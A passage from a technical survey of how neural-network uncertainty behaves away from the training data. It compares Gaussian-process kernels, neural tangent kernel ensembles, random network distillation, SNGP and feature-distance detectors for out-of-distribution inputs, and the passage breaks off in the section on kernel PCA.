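D'Angelo and Henning compared kernels on a problem small enough to plot. They drew 20 training inputs from two round clusters in the plane, centred at (−2, −2) and (2, 2), with variance 0.5 in each coordinate. They treated the task as regression with a noise variance of 0.02 so they could compute the Gaussian process posterior exactly. The Gaussian kernel had ℓ = 1, and the ReLU and cosine networks had weight and bias variances of 1.

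With the Gaussian kernel, the posterior standard deviation was low around the two clusters and high elsewhere. An infinitely wide cosine network showed qualitatively the same pattern, but the uncertainty of an infinitely wide two-layer ReLU network did not follow the clusters. All the architectures predicted the targets well near the training inputs, so good predictions there are weak evidence of how the variance behaves elsewhere.

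We can see why the ReLU network fails by keeping one training input at each cluster centre and using one hidden layer. The table gives the predictive variances for this case, with the same noise, weight and bias variances.

| Test input | Gaussian kernel | ReLU kernel |
|---|---|---|
| (2.7, 1.3), inside a cluster | 0.632 | 0.249 |
| (0, 0), between the clusters | 0.999 | 0.356 |
| (6, 6), beyond a cluster | 1.000 | 2.83 |
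| (−6, 6), off to the side | 1.000 | 14.5 |

The Gaussian variance is close to its maximum at all three inputs outside the clusters. The ReLU variance mostly reflects an input's direction and distance from the origin. At the point between the clusters, it is only slightly higher than at an ordinary input and 40 times smaller than at the point off to the side.

D'Angelo and Henning give two reasons why the density analogy fails for the ReLU kernel. The prior variance isn't constant, and when they plotted the kernel's values against the distance between inputs, they found no clear relation. Two nearby inputs can have a smaller kernel value than two distant ones because the distant ones have larger norms.

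The cosine result may be slightly too favorable. With a bias variance of 1, the extra kernel term that makes x resemble −x keeps 14% of its strength, so the variance could be somewhat too low for an unfamiliar input opposite a training cluster. This experiment can't test for that because its two clusters are mirror images of each other, so the region opposite each cluster also contains training data.

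### Finite networks give the same picture

D'Angelo and Henning found that the uncertainty of finite networks resembled that of infinitely wide ones even at moderate widths, which suggests that these results are not peculiar to infinite width. Exact conditioning is intractable for finite networks, so they used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which simulates a particle moving through the space of weights and treats its positions along the way as approximate draws from the posterior. They ran five chains of 5,000 steps each, discarded the first 1,000 steps as a warm-up and collected 1,000 weight settings.

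They repeated the comparison as a classification problem, with 5 hidden units in the ReLU network, 100 in the cosine network and 500 in a radial-basis network. The sampled ReLU networks again agreed with one another in parts of the plane with no training inputs. The density analogy doesn't strictly apply to classification, because it depends on a formula for the posterior variance that no longer holds.

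The variance away from the training data depends on the distribution of the weights as well as the architecture. In a one-dimensional regression, D'Angelo and Henning sampled the same network under two weight distributions, only one of which divided the weight variance by the layer width. Both fitted the data well, but their uncertainties away from the data differed greatly.

The Ridgelet prior is a method for choosing the weight distribution so that the network approximates a Gaussian process with a better kernel, but the two match only on a region that the user specifies. In an example from D'Angelo and Henning, draws from a tanh network with 3,000 hidden units resemble the target process inside this region but not outside it. The user would therefore have to know in advance where the unfamiliar inputs will be.

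### Radial-basis networks

A radial-basis network replaces ReLUs with Gaussian bumps. Hidden unit j outputs exp(−‖x − μ_j‖²/(2σ_g²)), where μ_j is the centre of the bump and σ_g its width. The centres are random, with variance σ_μ² in each coordinate. As the number of units grows, the network converges to a Gaussian process with the kernel

k(x, x′) = σ_b² + A exp(−‖x‖²/(2σ_m²)) exp(−‖x − x′‖²/(2σ_s²)) exp(−‖x′‖²/(2σ_m²))

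Here A is a constant, σ_m² = 2σ_μ² + σ_g² and σ_s² = 2σ_g² + σ_g⁴/σ_μ². The middle factor is a Gaussian kernel. The outer factors appear because the random centres cluster around the origin. Few centres lie far from the origin, so every network outputs little more than its bias there.

Setting x′ = x gives the prior variance, σ_b² + A exp(−‖x‖²/σ_m²). With σ_μ² = 100 and σ_g² = 1, the second term falls to 61% of its maximum at a distance of 10 from the origin, to 14% at 20 and to 1% at 30. The posterior variance can't exceed the prior variance, so it falls too. In the two-cluster experiment, the radial-basis network's uncertainty was high around the clusters but declined towards the edges of the plot. A detector with this kernel could therefore miss inputs that are very far from the origin.

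Increasing σ_μ² moves the decline outwards, and in the limit the outer factors disappear. Henning and colleagues tested a finite network with 500 hidden units and σ_μ² = 100 on a harder problem, with 50 training inputs in two concentric rings. Its uncertainty was high at the empty centre and in the gap between the rings. ReLU networks did not give high uncertainty in either place. Their prior variance is lowest at the centre, which the training inputs surround.

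### Adding ReLUs far from the data

Cosine and radial-basis networks are rare in practice, so it would help to fix ReLU networks instead. *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2021) addresses classifiers that remain too confident far from the training data even after accounting for uncertainty in their weights.

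Suppose we multiply an input by α. Far enough out, a ReLU network is linear along this ray, so its mean output m grows in proportion to α and the variance v of the output in proportion to α². For two classes, a standard approximation to the predicted probability is the logistic function of

m/√(1 + πv/8)

The numerator and denominator both grow in proportion to α, so the confidence approaches a constant. For example, it approaches 96% when m = 2α and v = α². Infinite width does not prevent this, because the variance of the ReLU kernel also grows only quadratically.

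Kristiadi and colleagues therefore add a Gaussian process whose variance grows faster. In one dimension, they build it from ReLUs of the form max(0, x − c), with the kinks c evenly spaced from zero to infinity, and let their number grow without limit. At a positive input x, only the units with kinks below x are active. Adding up their squared outputs gives the variance

s² ∫₀ˣ (x − c)² dc = s²x³/3

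where s² sets the scale. A mirrored set of ReLUs covers negative inputs, and for several coordinates they average the one-dimensional kernels. Each step outwards activates more units, which explains the cubic growth. In the ratio above, the denominator now grows in proportion to α^(3/2) and the numerator still in proportion to α, so the ratio tends to zero. Under the same approximations, they prove that the confidence in each of C classes tends to 1/C.

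The extension needs no retraining. The added kernel is nearly zero close to the origin, so if the data are centred and scaled to lie there, conditioning on them hardly affects the added process. We can then add its prior variance to the variance of the trained network without changing the mean prediction. When Kristiadi and colleagues scaled up test images from four datasets, the confidence of the extended networks dropped to the uniform level at fairly small values of α.

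The cubic term solves a problem with the model's confidence, which is separate from ranking inputs by variance. Quadratic growth in the variance is often enough to rank distant inputs above ordinary ones. The cubic term matters when the detector uses the class probabilities, or when the training data have removed most of the variance along a particular ray.

The extension adds little variance near the data, which makes it easy to add but also ineffective there. With s² = 1 and one coordinate, the added variance is 333 at a distance of 10 from the origin but only 0.04 at 0.5. It also depends on the distance from the origin rather than from the training inputs, so it would be exactly zero at the empty point between the two clusters in the earlier experiment.

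Kristiadi and colleagues therefore also apply the kernel to the hidden layers of the trained network, where an unfamiliar input may lie further from the training data than in the input space. They tested this version on OOD detection, using five OOD datasets for each training set. The base model was a trained network with a Gaussian approximation to the posterior of its last-layer weights. The table gives the average false-positive rate, in percent, at a true-positive rate of 95% (lower is better).

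| Training set | Base model | Extended, tuned on ordinary images | Extended, also tuned on noise images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 24.8 | 3.9 | 3.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 29.8 | 29.6 | 24.2 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 15.7 | 13.8 | 9.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 69.5 | 65.8 | 63.0 |

The gain is large on MNIST and modest elsewhere. On CIFAR-10 it nearly disappears unless the tuning includes synthetic noise images as OOD examples. That tuning slightly worsens the match between confidence and accuracy on ordinary images. Each layer has only one scale s², and a value large enough to flag unfamiliar inputs close to the data also adds variance to nearby ordinary inputs.

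## Deep ensembles and random network distillation

Few people condition random networks on data exactly. A more common way to estimate uncertainty is to train several networks, called a deep ensemble, on the same data from different random initial weights and measure how much their outputs vary. Random network distillation (RND) produces a similar score with a single trained network.

For very wide networks, both scores are squared distances from the test embedding to a point in the span of the training embeddings, using the same embeddings as before. Training determines that point, which usually isn't the nearest one in the span.

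### The neural tangent kernel

Let ∇f(x) be the gradient of a network's output at x, the list of its derivatives with respect to every weight. If the weights change by a small amount Δw, the output changes by about ∇f(x)·Δw. Gradient descent on the squared loss, ½ Σ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)², changes the weights by −η Σ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)∇f(xᵢ), where η is the step size. The output at any input x therefore changes by

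−η Σ Θ(x, xᵢ)(f(xᵢ) − yᵢ), where Θ(x, x′) = ∇f(x)·∇f(x′)

Θ is the neural tangent kernel (NTK). It is a kernel because it is an inner product of embeddings, here the gradients. If Θ(x, xᵢ) is large, correcting an error at xᵢ also changes the output at x.

In a network of ordinary size, Θ depends on the random initial weights and changes during training. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler showed in 2018 that both effects disappear as the hidden layers become infinitely wide. With so many weights, each one needs to move very little to fit the data, so the gradients stay nearly constant.

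Their result assumes that every weight starts with variance 1 and that the network itself divides each layer's sums by the square root of the previous layer's width. Networks usually have the scaling built into the initial weights instead. He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel*, note that both versions give the same distribution of initial functions but scale the gradients differently. The NNGP kernel alone therefore doesn't determine the NTK.

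For a ReLU network with one hidden layer and no biases, we can derive the NTK from the formula for the output:

f(x) = [v₁ max(0, u₁·x) + … + v_H max(0, u_H·x)]/√H

The derivative with respect to v_j is the output of hidden unit j, divided by √H. For a wide network, the inner product of these derivatives at two inputs is the NNGP kernel k(x, x′). The derivative with respect to u_j is v_j x/√H if the unit is active and zero otherwise. A unit is active for both inputs with probability (π − θ)/(2π), where θ is the angle between them. Adding the two contributions gives

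Θ(x, x′) = k(x, x′) + (x·x′)(π − θ)/(2π)

For an input of length 1, Θ(x, x) = 1, twice the NNGP value of 0.5. For two perpendicular inputs of length 1, the second term is zero, so both kernels equal 0.159.

Deeper networks follow a recursion similar to the one for the NNGP kernel:

Θ_next(x, x′) = k_next(x, x′) + Θ_prev(x, x′) σ_w² E[g′(z) g′(z′)]

The recursion starts from Θ₀ = k₀, and g′ is the derivative of the activation function. At any depth, the last layer's weights contribute exactly the NNGP kernel, and the earlier layers contribute the rest.

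### Training to convergence

Write X for the training inputs, Y for their labels and f₀ for the network's function before training. Suppose that Θ is constant, the steps are tiny and every step uses the whole training set. The errors on the training inputs then shrink by the matrix factor e^(−tΘ(X,X)) after a training time t, which is the number of steps times the step size. Adding up the corresponding changes at x gives

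f_t(x) = f₀(x) + Θ(x, X)Θ(X, X)⁻¹(I − e^(−tΘ(X,X)))(Y − f₀(X))

If Θ(X, X) is invertible, the exponential vanishes as training continues, leaving

f(x) = f₀(x) + Θ(x, X)Θ(X, X)⁻¹(Y − f₀(X))

The trained network is its initial function plus a correction. We compute the correction by interpolating the differences between the labels and the initial outputs with the kernel Θ. At a training input, the corrected output equals the label. Far from the data, the correction depends on how Θ extrapolates.

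### The variance of a wide ensemble

Let a = Θ(X, X)⁻¹Θ(X, x) be the column of interpolation coefficients for the test input x. The trained output is then

f(x) = Σ aᵢyᵢ + [f₀(x) − Σ aᵢf₀(xᵢ)]

The first sum is the same for every member of the ensemble, because neither Θ nor the labels depend on the initial weights. The bracket differs between members and averages to zero. Its variance is the mean squared error of predicting a random network's output at x with a weighted sum of its outputs at the training inputs. So the ensemble variance is

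E[(f₀(x) − Σ aᵢf₀(xᵢ))²] = ‖φ(x) − Σ aᵢφ(xᵢ)‖²

where φ is the NNGP embedding. The labels have dropped out, as they did for the posterior variance.

The coefficients come from the NTK, but the lengths and angles come from the NNGP kernel. The nearest point in the span has coefficients K⁻¹k(x), which involve only the NNGP kernel, so the ensemble variance is at least the squared distance to the span.

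Changing the coefficients can more than double the ensemble variance, as a small example shows. Each member is the sum of a frozen random function with the Gaussian kernel exp(−(x − x′)²/2) and a line w₀ + w₁x that starts at zero. Gradient descent trains only the line, so the NTK is 1 + xx′, and the trained line exactly matches the differences between the labels and the frozen function at the training inputs. With training inputs 0 and 2 and test input 1, the coefficients are (0.5, 0.5) and the ensemble variance is 0.355, barely above 0.352, the minimum over all choices of coefficients. If a trainable step function replaces the line, with one constant below 1.5 and another from 1.5 upwards, the correction at 1 equals the correction at 0 and does not depend on the one at 2. The coefficients are then (1, 0), and the variance is 0.787.

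| Test input | Squared distance to the span | Ensemble with a trainable line | Ensemble with a trainable step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.352 | 0.355 | 0.787 |
| 3 | 0.627 | 1.49 | 0.787 |
| 10 | 1.000 | 36.6 | 2.00 |

At input 10, the variance before training is 1. Training the line raises it to 36.6, because the line extrapolates the gaps with coefficients of −4 and 5. By contrast, the exact posterior variance never increases when data are added. The increase helps a detector here because it makes the distant input stand out more.

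The two quantities agree everywhere if Θ is a multiple of the NNGP kernel, because the multiple cancels in the coefficients. They also agree if gradient descent trains only the last layer, since the last layer's part of the NTK is the NNGP kernel. He et al. point out that this would turn the hidden layers into fixed random features. When gradient descent trains all layers, the quantities can still agree at particular inputs, such as the training inputs, where both are zero.

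In a ReLU network without biases, the predictive variance is zero for a brightened copy cx of a training image x. Both kernels scale in proportion to c, so both give x a coefficient of c and every other training image a coefficient of zero. All members of an infinitely wide ensemble of this kind therefore make the same prediction for cx, however large their initial random weights were. The exact posterior also has zero variance there.

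When the labels are noisy, each ensemble member trains on its own noisy copy of them, and a penalty on the distance from the initial weights keeps it from fitting the noise exactly. The coefficients a become (Θ(X, X) + σ²I)⁻¹Θ(X, x), and the variance gains the term σ²|a|². The variance is again at least as large as the NNGP posterior variance with the same noise.

### Random network distillation

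An ensemble of ten networks takes ten times as much training as one. Burda, Edwards and colleagues proposed RND in 2019 as a cheaper novelty score for reinforcement learning. It has four steps:

1. Draw a target network g with random weights and K outputs, and freeze it.
2. Draw a predictor network u with the same architecture and independent random weights.
3. Train u on the training inputs to reproduce the outputs of g, using the squared loss. No labels are needed.
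4. For a test input x, return the average of (u_j(x) − g_j(x))² over the K outputs.

The predictor matches the target on the training inputs. Elsewhere it may not, and the remaining error is the score.

Zanger, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference*, worked out what this error measures for infinitely wide networks. Take a single output first. The predictor follows the formula for a trained network, with g(X) in place of the labels. Subtracting g(x) from both sides gives the error after training:

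ε(x) = ε₀(x) − Σ aᵢε₀(xᵢ)

Here ε₀ = u₀ − g is the error before training, and the coefficients a are those of the ensemble. This has the same form as the random part of an ensemble member's output. The only difference is that ε₀ is a difference of two independent random networks, so its kernel is 2k. The expected squared error is therefore

E[ε(x)²] = 2‖φ(x) − Σ aᵢφ(xᵢ)‖²

which is twice the ensemble variance. In the example with the trainable line, it would be 0.709 at input 1.

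The preprint by Zanger and colleagues is inconsistent about this factor. Its single-output corollary equates the expected squared error with the ensemble variance, but the proof sketch below it divides by 2. The multi-output theorem correctly includes a factor of ½. The factor doesn't affect AUROC, but a user who applies an ensemble's threshold to raw RND errors would flag too many inputs.

The same derivation applies when the target and predictor have different architectures. The expected error is the sum of two squared distances, one in each network's embedding, both computed with the predictor's coefficients. A target that varies strongly between familiar inputs will therefore raise the score even where an ensemble of predictors would agree.

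### How many outputs RND needs

Zanger and colleagues show that the K outputs of one network are statistically independent in the infinite-width limit and remain so during training, even though they share all their hidden layers. RND with K outputs therefore provides K independent errors. Half the mean of their squares has exactly the same distribution as the sample variance of an ensemble of K + 1 networks. The ensemble needs one more network because computing its sample variance requires estimating its mean, while the RND error has a known mean of zero.

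This distribution is the true variance times a chi-squared variable with K degrees of freedom, divided by K. Its relative standard deviation is √(2/K), which is 71% for an ensemble of five networks (K = 4) and 6% for RND with 512 outputs (K = 512). Suppose every OOD input has exactly twice the true variance of every ordinary input, and the ensemble's disagreements at different inputs are uncorrelated. Exact variances would separate the two groups perfectly, but the estimates from an ensemble of five would have an expected AUROC of only 0.74.

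Extra outputs in RND take little compute compared with extra networks in an ensemble, but their independence relies on infinite width. In a finite network, the outputs share imperfect hidden features, so their errors can be correlated. Averaging more outputs then removes less of the noise than the theorem implies.

### Adding the missing variance

The variance of a standard wide ensemble is not the posterior variance of any Gaussian process in general, because it mixes two kernels. He and colleagues proposed a way to make the kernels match. Their method adds a random function δ to each member and keeps it fixed during training:

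δ(x) = ∇f₀(x)·w*

The gradient is taken at the member's initial weights. The vector w* is a fresh set of random weights whose last-layer entries are zero. For wide networks, δ is a Gaussian process with kernel Θ − k and is independent of f₀. The sum f₀ + δ therefore has kernel Θ, while the gradients that govern training are unchanged. After training, the variance is

Θ(x, x) − Θ(x, X)Θ(X, X)⁻¹Θ(X, x)

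This is the noise-free posterior variance of a Gaussian process with kernel Θ, or equivalently the squared distance to the span of the training gradients.

He and colleagues proved that this variance is at least as large as that of a standard ensemble. We can see why by splitting the NTK embedding into two perpendicular parts: φ(x), whose inner products give k, and η(x), whose inner products give Θ − k. The NTK coefficients minimise the total squared distance, which is

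‖φ(x) − Σ aᵢφ(xᵢ)‖² + ‖η(x) − Σ aᵢη(xᵢ)‖²

The first term is the variance of the standard ensemble, and the second is the contribution from δ. δ is also the reason a standard ensemble misses the minimum in φ alone, because the ensemble's coefficients are a compromise between the two parts.

The table compares the three variances for the ReLU network above, with a single training input of length 1 and test inputs of the same length.

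| Angle to the training input | NNGP posterior | Standard ensemble | Ensemble with δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 60° | 0.315 | 0.324 | 0.778 |
| 90° | 0.449 | 0.462 | 0.975 |
| 180° | 0.500 | 0.500 | 1.000 |

The standard ensemble's variance is within 3% of the NNGP posterior variance at every angle shown. Adding δ roughly doubles the variance, but the inputs rank in the same order in all three columns. A larger variance makes predictions more cautious but doesn't necessarily improve out-of-distribution detection.

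The 2020 tests mostly measured this caution. On a one-dimensional regression with 20 training inputs in two clusters, ensembles of 20 networks with δ closely matched the exact NTK posterior, while standard ensembles were more confident away from the data. On 2008 flight-delay records, He and colleagues trained on the first 700,000 flights and tested on later blocks of 100,000. Their ensembles did slightly worse than standard ones when the test flights resembled the training flights and better when they differed more.

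They also trained ensembles of ten small networks on MNIST and tested them on a mixture of MNIST digits and notMNIST letters, counting every answer to a letter as wrong. Among the inputs that received a confidence above 0.6, the error was over 15% lower with δ than without it, but the error on ordinary digits was about 0.2% higher. This measure depends on the level of confidence as well as the ranking, so we can't infer from it how much the AUROC would improve.

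The methods did not clearly differ when trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on unfamiliar images of house numbers from SVHN. The result depended on the scale He and colleagues chose for the numerical class labels. When all methods used the same scale, the ensembles with δ did better on SVHN and slightly worse on CIFAR-10. Confidence depends on both the ensemble's variance and the gap between class scores. In a wide ensemble, the labels affect the gap but not the variance.

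### A Bayesian version of RND

Zanger and colleagues use the same construction to change what RND measures. Instead of a second random network, the target is

g̃(x) = ∇u₀(x)·w*

where u₀ is the predictor before training. This target has kernel Θ − k. The predictor's own initial function contributes k, so the initial error has kernel Θ. After training, its variance at x is exactly the NTK posterior variance. No factor of ½ is needed, because the target supplies only the missing part of the kernel instead of a second copy of k.

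With several outputs, each output's error function is an independent draw from the NTK posterior, shifted to have mean zero. To sample a prediction, we pick an output at random and add its error to an estimate of the posterior mean. We estimate this mean by training a wide network on the real labels, after subtracting its initial function so that its output starts at zero. K outputs give at most K independent samples.

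Zanger and colleagues call this the exact Bayesian posterior of an infinitely wide neural network. It is the exact posterior for a Gaussian process whose prior kernel is the NTK, but the outputs of a wide network with random weights have the NNGP kernel. Placing a Gaussian prior on the weights and conditioning on the data therefore gives the NNGP posterior, whose variance is the squared distance to the span. The NTK posterior belongs to a linear model that has random coefficients and uses the gradients at the initial weights as features.

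To test both equalities at finite width, Zanger and colleagues trained ensembles of 512 networks and compared them with a single RND model with 512 outputs. The networks had two layers and used the SiLU activation, a smooth function similar to the ReLU. They used 10 training inputs and 5,000 test inputs, each with three coordinates drawn from the same Gaussian distribution. The labels for the ensembles were the sum of the coordinates minus twice their product. They trained with full-batch gradient descent at a learning rate of 0.1.

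The average squared difference between the ensemble variance and the corresponding RND error fell sharply as the networks widened, for both standard and Bayesian RND. The results appear only as plots. Some difference should remain at any width, because two independent estimates from about 512 samples typically differ by about 9%. The experiment supports the mathematics on a very small problem, but it contains no separate OOD inputs, so it doesn't test detection. The theory also assumes a fixed training set, whereas RND was originally used in reinforcement learning, where new inputs keep arriving.

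### Predicting the variance with one network

We can also compute the NTK posterior variance by ordinary regression. After training on labels Y, a wide network whose output starts at zero predicts Θ(x, X)Θ(X, X)⁻¹Y at x. If the labels are the kernel values Θ(X, x) for one test input x, the prediction at x is the term we subtract from Θ(x, x) to get the variance. *Contextual Similarity Distillation* (Zanger, Van der Vaart et al., 2025) builds on this observation.

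We can check it on the earlier example by using the Gaussian kernel as the NTK. For test input 1, the labels at 0 and 2 are both 0.607. The interpolating function equals 0.648 at 1, so we get the same variance as before, 1 − 0.648 = 0.352, without a matrix inversion or an ensemble.

This simple form requires a new training run for every test input. Contextual similarity distillation avoids that by training one model g(x, c) with an extra argument c, called the context. For each context, the label at training input xᵢ is Θ(xᵢ, c). The model computes one vector from x and another from c and returns their inner product. At test time, we set both arguments to the test input, and the estimated variance is

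Θ(x, x) − g(x, x)

The method then depends on how well g generalises to contexts absent from training. This is a weakness for OOD detection, since an unfamiliar input is also an unfamiliar context. If g is too large for such an input, the estimated variance is too low and can even become negative. Zanger and colleagues suggest adding unlabelled inputs from the domain of interest, or altered copies of the training inputs, as contexts. If those unlabelled inputs include examples of the OOD data, the detector has information that an ordinary ensemble doesn't.

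Zanger and colleagues tested the method on MNIST and three similar image sets, and as an exploration bonus in a video game. They found it competitive with ensembles and sometimes better. Its output is strictly the variance of an ensemble with δ, although they describe it as the variance of a deep ensemble. In the ReLU example, that variance at 90 degrees is 0.975 with δ and 0.462 without it.

### Ensembles of finite width

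An ensemble of finite networks has a second source of variation. Its members start from different functions, and they also have different NTKs, so they interpolate the same data differently. Kobayashi, Vilimelis Aceituno and von Oswald (2022), in *Disentangling the Predictive Variance of Deep Ensembles through the Neural Tangent Kernel*, separate these effects for networks that train approximately as linear models. For networks with h units per hidden layer, they approximate the variance by the sum of four main terms:

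- the variance from the initial functions, with the average NTK in place of each member's own, which tends to the infinite-width formula
- the variance from the random NTKs alone, as if every member started at zero
- a term from the interaction between initial functions and random NTKs
- a covariance term

The last three shrink in proportion to 1/h, and what the approximation leaves out shrinks in proportion to 1/h².

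The second term is the variance of Θ(x, X)Θ(X, X)⁻¹Y over random NTKs, so it depends on the labels, and doubling every label quadruples it. The variance of a real ensemble therefore depends partly on the labels, although the infinite-width formula would suggest that it doesn't. In a two-dimensional example with 300 networks of 512 hidden units each, the contribution from initial functions followed the distance to the training inputs, while that from random NTKs followed the angle to them.

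A more detailed formula would not help much. Kobayashi and colleagues argue that the difference between real training and its linear approximation is of order 1/h, so it would outweigh any smaller terms. Their proof assumes that the NTK changes during training by an amount proportional to 1/h. Experiments support this assumption, but only a bound of 1/√h has been proven.

We can remove either source of variation. If we subtract each member's initial function before training, every member starts at zero, and only the effect of the random NTKs remains. To leave only the effect of the initial functions, we give all members the same initial weights, subtract their shared initial function, and add a different frozen random network to each before training. Kobayashi and colleagues compared these variants in 2022, using ensembles of five networks trained on CIFAR-10 or MNIST. The table gives the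 AUROC of the ensemble variance.

| Training set and OOD set | Standard ensemble | Random NTKs only | Initial functions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, SVHN | 0.557 | 0.554 | 0.455 |
| CIFAR-10, LSUN (scenes) | 0.884 | 0.791 | 0.864 |
| CIFAR-10, iSUN (scenes) | 0.864 | 0.781 | 0.845 |
| MNIST, FashionMNIST (clothes) | 0.974 | 0.924 | 0.988 |
| MNIST, E-MNIST (characters) | 0.930 | 0.873 | 0.943 |
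| MNIST, K-MNIST (Japanese characters) | 0.991 | 0.962 | 0.995 |

On MNIST, removing the variation between NTKs improved detection on all three OOD sets. On CIFAR-10, the standard ensemble did best on all three, but barely beat chance on house numbers. The variant with only initial functions fell below chance there, so it tended to rank house numbers as more familiar than ordinary CIFAR-10 images. Neither source of variation is consistently more useful. Kobayashi and colleagues presented these results as evidence that the sources behave differently and didn't claim that the methods were competitive at detection.

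The exact formulas also require the squared loss, but classifiers are usually trained with cross-entropy. With this loss, the error that drives each training step is a nonlinear function of the network's outputs, so the linear equation for training does not hold even if Θ stays constant.

The stronger assumption is that the NTK, Θ, stays constant during training. Gradient descent changes every weight in an infinitely wide network, but the NTK, like the NNGP kernel, is fixed before any labels are used, so the network learns no features from them. Zanger and colleagues leave open how closely RND and ensembles agree in networks that do learn features.

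Kobayashi and colleagues also tested their variants on ensembles of eight WideResNet 28-10 networks, which are much larger convolutional networks, trained on CIFAR-10. With either loss, subtracting the initial functions improved detection on most OOD sets, the opposite of the pattern on MNIST, although they used a lenient threshold for statistical significance (p < 0.2). They don't claim their theory holds for this network, because its NTK may change substantially during training. If it does, a fixed kernel can't describe which inputs the trained network treats as similar.

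## Distance scores on learned features

Most distance-based detectors for images use a trained network, because a kernel fixed before training can't reflect which differences between images matter for the labels. The feature vector h(x) of an input x is the output of the network's last hidden layer, just before the linear layer that produces the class scores. The detector measures distances between these vectors instead of between images.

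Learned features also have practical advantages. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 coordinates, while ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, reduces it to 2,048 features, which it computes anyway to make its prediction. The formulas for the predictive variance still apply with h(x) in place of x, but the variance now depends on the labels because the features are learned from them.

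### Feature collapse

Training rewards a classifier for ignoring whatever doesn't help to predict the labels. Suppose each input has two coordinates, shape and colour, and the network is

f(x) = v max(0, u₁x₁ + u₂x₂)

The training inputs are (1, 0) and (2, 0), so colour never varies. With a small penalty on large weights, training sets u₂ to zero. Suppose training ends with v = 1 and u₁ = 1, so the only feature is h(x) = max(0, x₁).

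The test input (2, 5) has a colour that never occurred in training, but its feature is 2, the same as that of the training input (2, 0). A Gaussian kernel on the raw inputs gives the test input a variance of almost 1. A Gaussian kernel on the feature gives it a noise-free variance of 0, and no other score computed from h can separate the two inputs. This is an example of feature collapse, in which training maps familiar and unfamiliar inputs to the same point, or to points too close together for distance to tell them apart.

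Any score computed from the features h(x) is also a function of the input x, so the best possible score on features can't have a higher AUROC than the best possible score on inputs. Learned features help only because the scores people use on raw images, such as distances between pixel values, have a much lower AUROC than the best possible score.

In neural collapse, a different effect with a similar name, the features of all training images in a class converge to the class mean late in training. This makes unfamiliar images easier to detect if their features stay far from the class means, but harder if training also moves those features toward the means.

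Ray (2026), in *Don't Collapse Your Features*, tested what happens when training deliberately tightens the classes. Centre loss penalises the squared distance from each training image's features to the centre of its class. Ray trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with and without this penalty and scored images mainly by Mahalanobis distance. For a class with mean μ and feature covariance Σ, the squared Mahalanobis distance is

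(h(x) − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h(x) − μ)

so a deviation counts for more in directions where training features vary little. The OOD images were house numbers from SVHN, 50 classes of CIFAR-100 with no counterpart in CIFAR-10, and Gaussian noise. The average AUROC was 0.9366 with centre loss and 0.9483 without it, although centre loss improved classification accuracy.

The gap is small, and Ray used one fixed random seed, so it could partly reflect ordinary variation between training runs. Ray's explanation is that overly tight clusters compress the margins between classes and distort the covariance. Tightness alone can't be the cause, because if the feature vectors of familiar and unfamiliar images all shrank by the same factor, the covariance would shrink too and every Mahalanobis distance would stay the same. Centre loss may have pulled unfamiliar images towards the classes, but the AUROCs don't show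 where those images' features lie. Ray also cites 2022 work by Haas and colleagues, in which scaling features to length 1 made neural collapse happen earlier and improved detection.

In the same experiments, nearest-neighbour distances scored 0.8967 and a deep ensemble scored 0.8827, but the comparison is uneven. Ray's detector ends with a small network trained to distinguish CIFAR-10 images from OOD examples, which can include 5,000 SVHN images. The test uses different SVHN images from the same source.

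Mahalanobis distance is closely related to predictive variance. For a linear kernel on centred features, the variance divided by the noise σ² approaches h(x)ᵀ(HᵀH)⁻¹h(x) as σ² approaches zero, where H is the table of training features. Multiplying this limit by the number of training inputs gives the squared Mahalanobis distance from the overall mean. Ray's version uses class means instead, so the distance between classes doesn't count as a sign of unfamiliarity.

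### SNGP: constraining the network during training

The spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process (SNGP) was an early attempt to prevent feature collapse. Liu, Lin, Padhy and colleagues proposed it in 2020 and extended it in 2022. It constrains the hidden layers and replaces the output layer with an approximate Gaussian process.

The constraint applies to residual blocks, which add a correction g(h) to their input h. Suppose the correction never changes by more than c times the change in its input, where c is below 1. Then

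(1 − c)‖h − h′‖ ≤ ‖h + g(h) − h′ − g(h′)‖ ≤ (1 + c)‖h − h′‖

so the block cannot map two different inputs to the same place. Spectral normalisation enforces the limit by rescaling a weight matrix whenever its largest singular value, the most it can stretch any vector, becomes too large. A network built only from such blocks would have to keep the colour in the example.

The guarantee weakens with depth. With c = 0.5 and eight blocks, the lower limit is 0.5⁸, or about 0.4%, of the original distance. Layers that reduce the number of coordinates have no such guarantee, since they must map some different inputs to the same output. The constraint also preserves distances between pixel grids, but people use learned features because those distances are a poor measure of similarity.

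The output layer applies random Fourier features to h(x) and trains only the weights on them. A Gaussian approximation to the posterior of those weights gives the variance by nearly the same matrix computation as before, except that each training input's contribution is multiplied by p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability of the class. For an image classified with p = 0.99, this factor is only 0.0099, so the variance may stay fairly high even near training images that the network classifies confidently.

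SNGP needs only one network, so it takes less compute than an ensemble, but users must train that network under the constraint from the start. It did poorly in *Richer Bayesian Last Layers with Subsampled NTK Features* (Calvo-Ordoñez, Plenk and colleagues, 2026), where SNGP trained on CIFAR-10 reached AUROCs of 0.85 against SVHN and 0.52 against CIFAR-100. The plain posterior variance on the last-layer features of an unconstrained network reached 0.88 and 0.62. Other settings might have suited SNGP better, but these results don't suggest that the constraint is necessary.

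### Kernel PCA: keeping only the leading directions

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which a dataset varies most. Fang and colleagues apply it to a trained classifier without changing the classifier. Their 2024 detector scales each feature vector to length 1, computes random Fourier features φ(x) for a Gaussian kernel, and subtracts the training mean m. If the columns of U are the q leading directions of the training data, the score is

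e(x) = ‖(I − UUᵀ)(φ(x) − m)‖

This is the length of whatever remains after projecting onto those q directions. They call it the reconstruction error.

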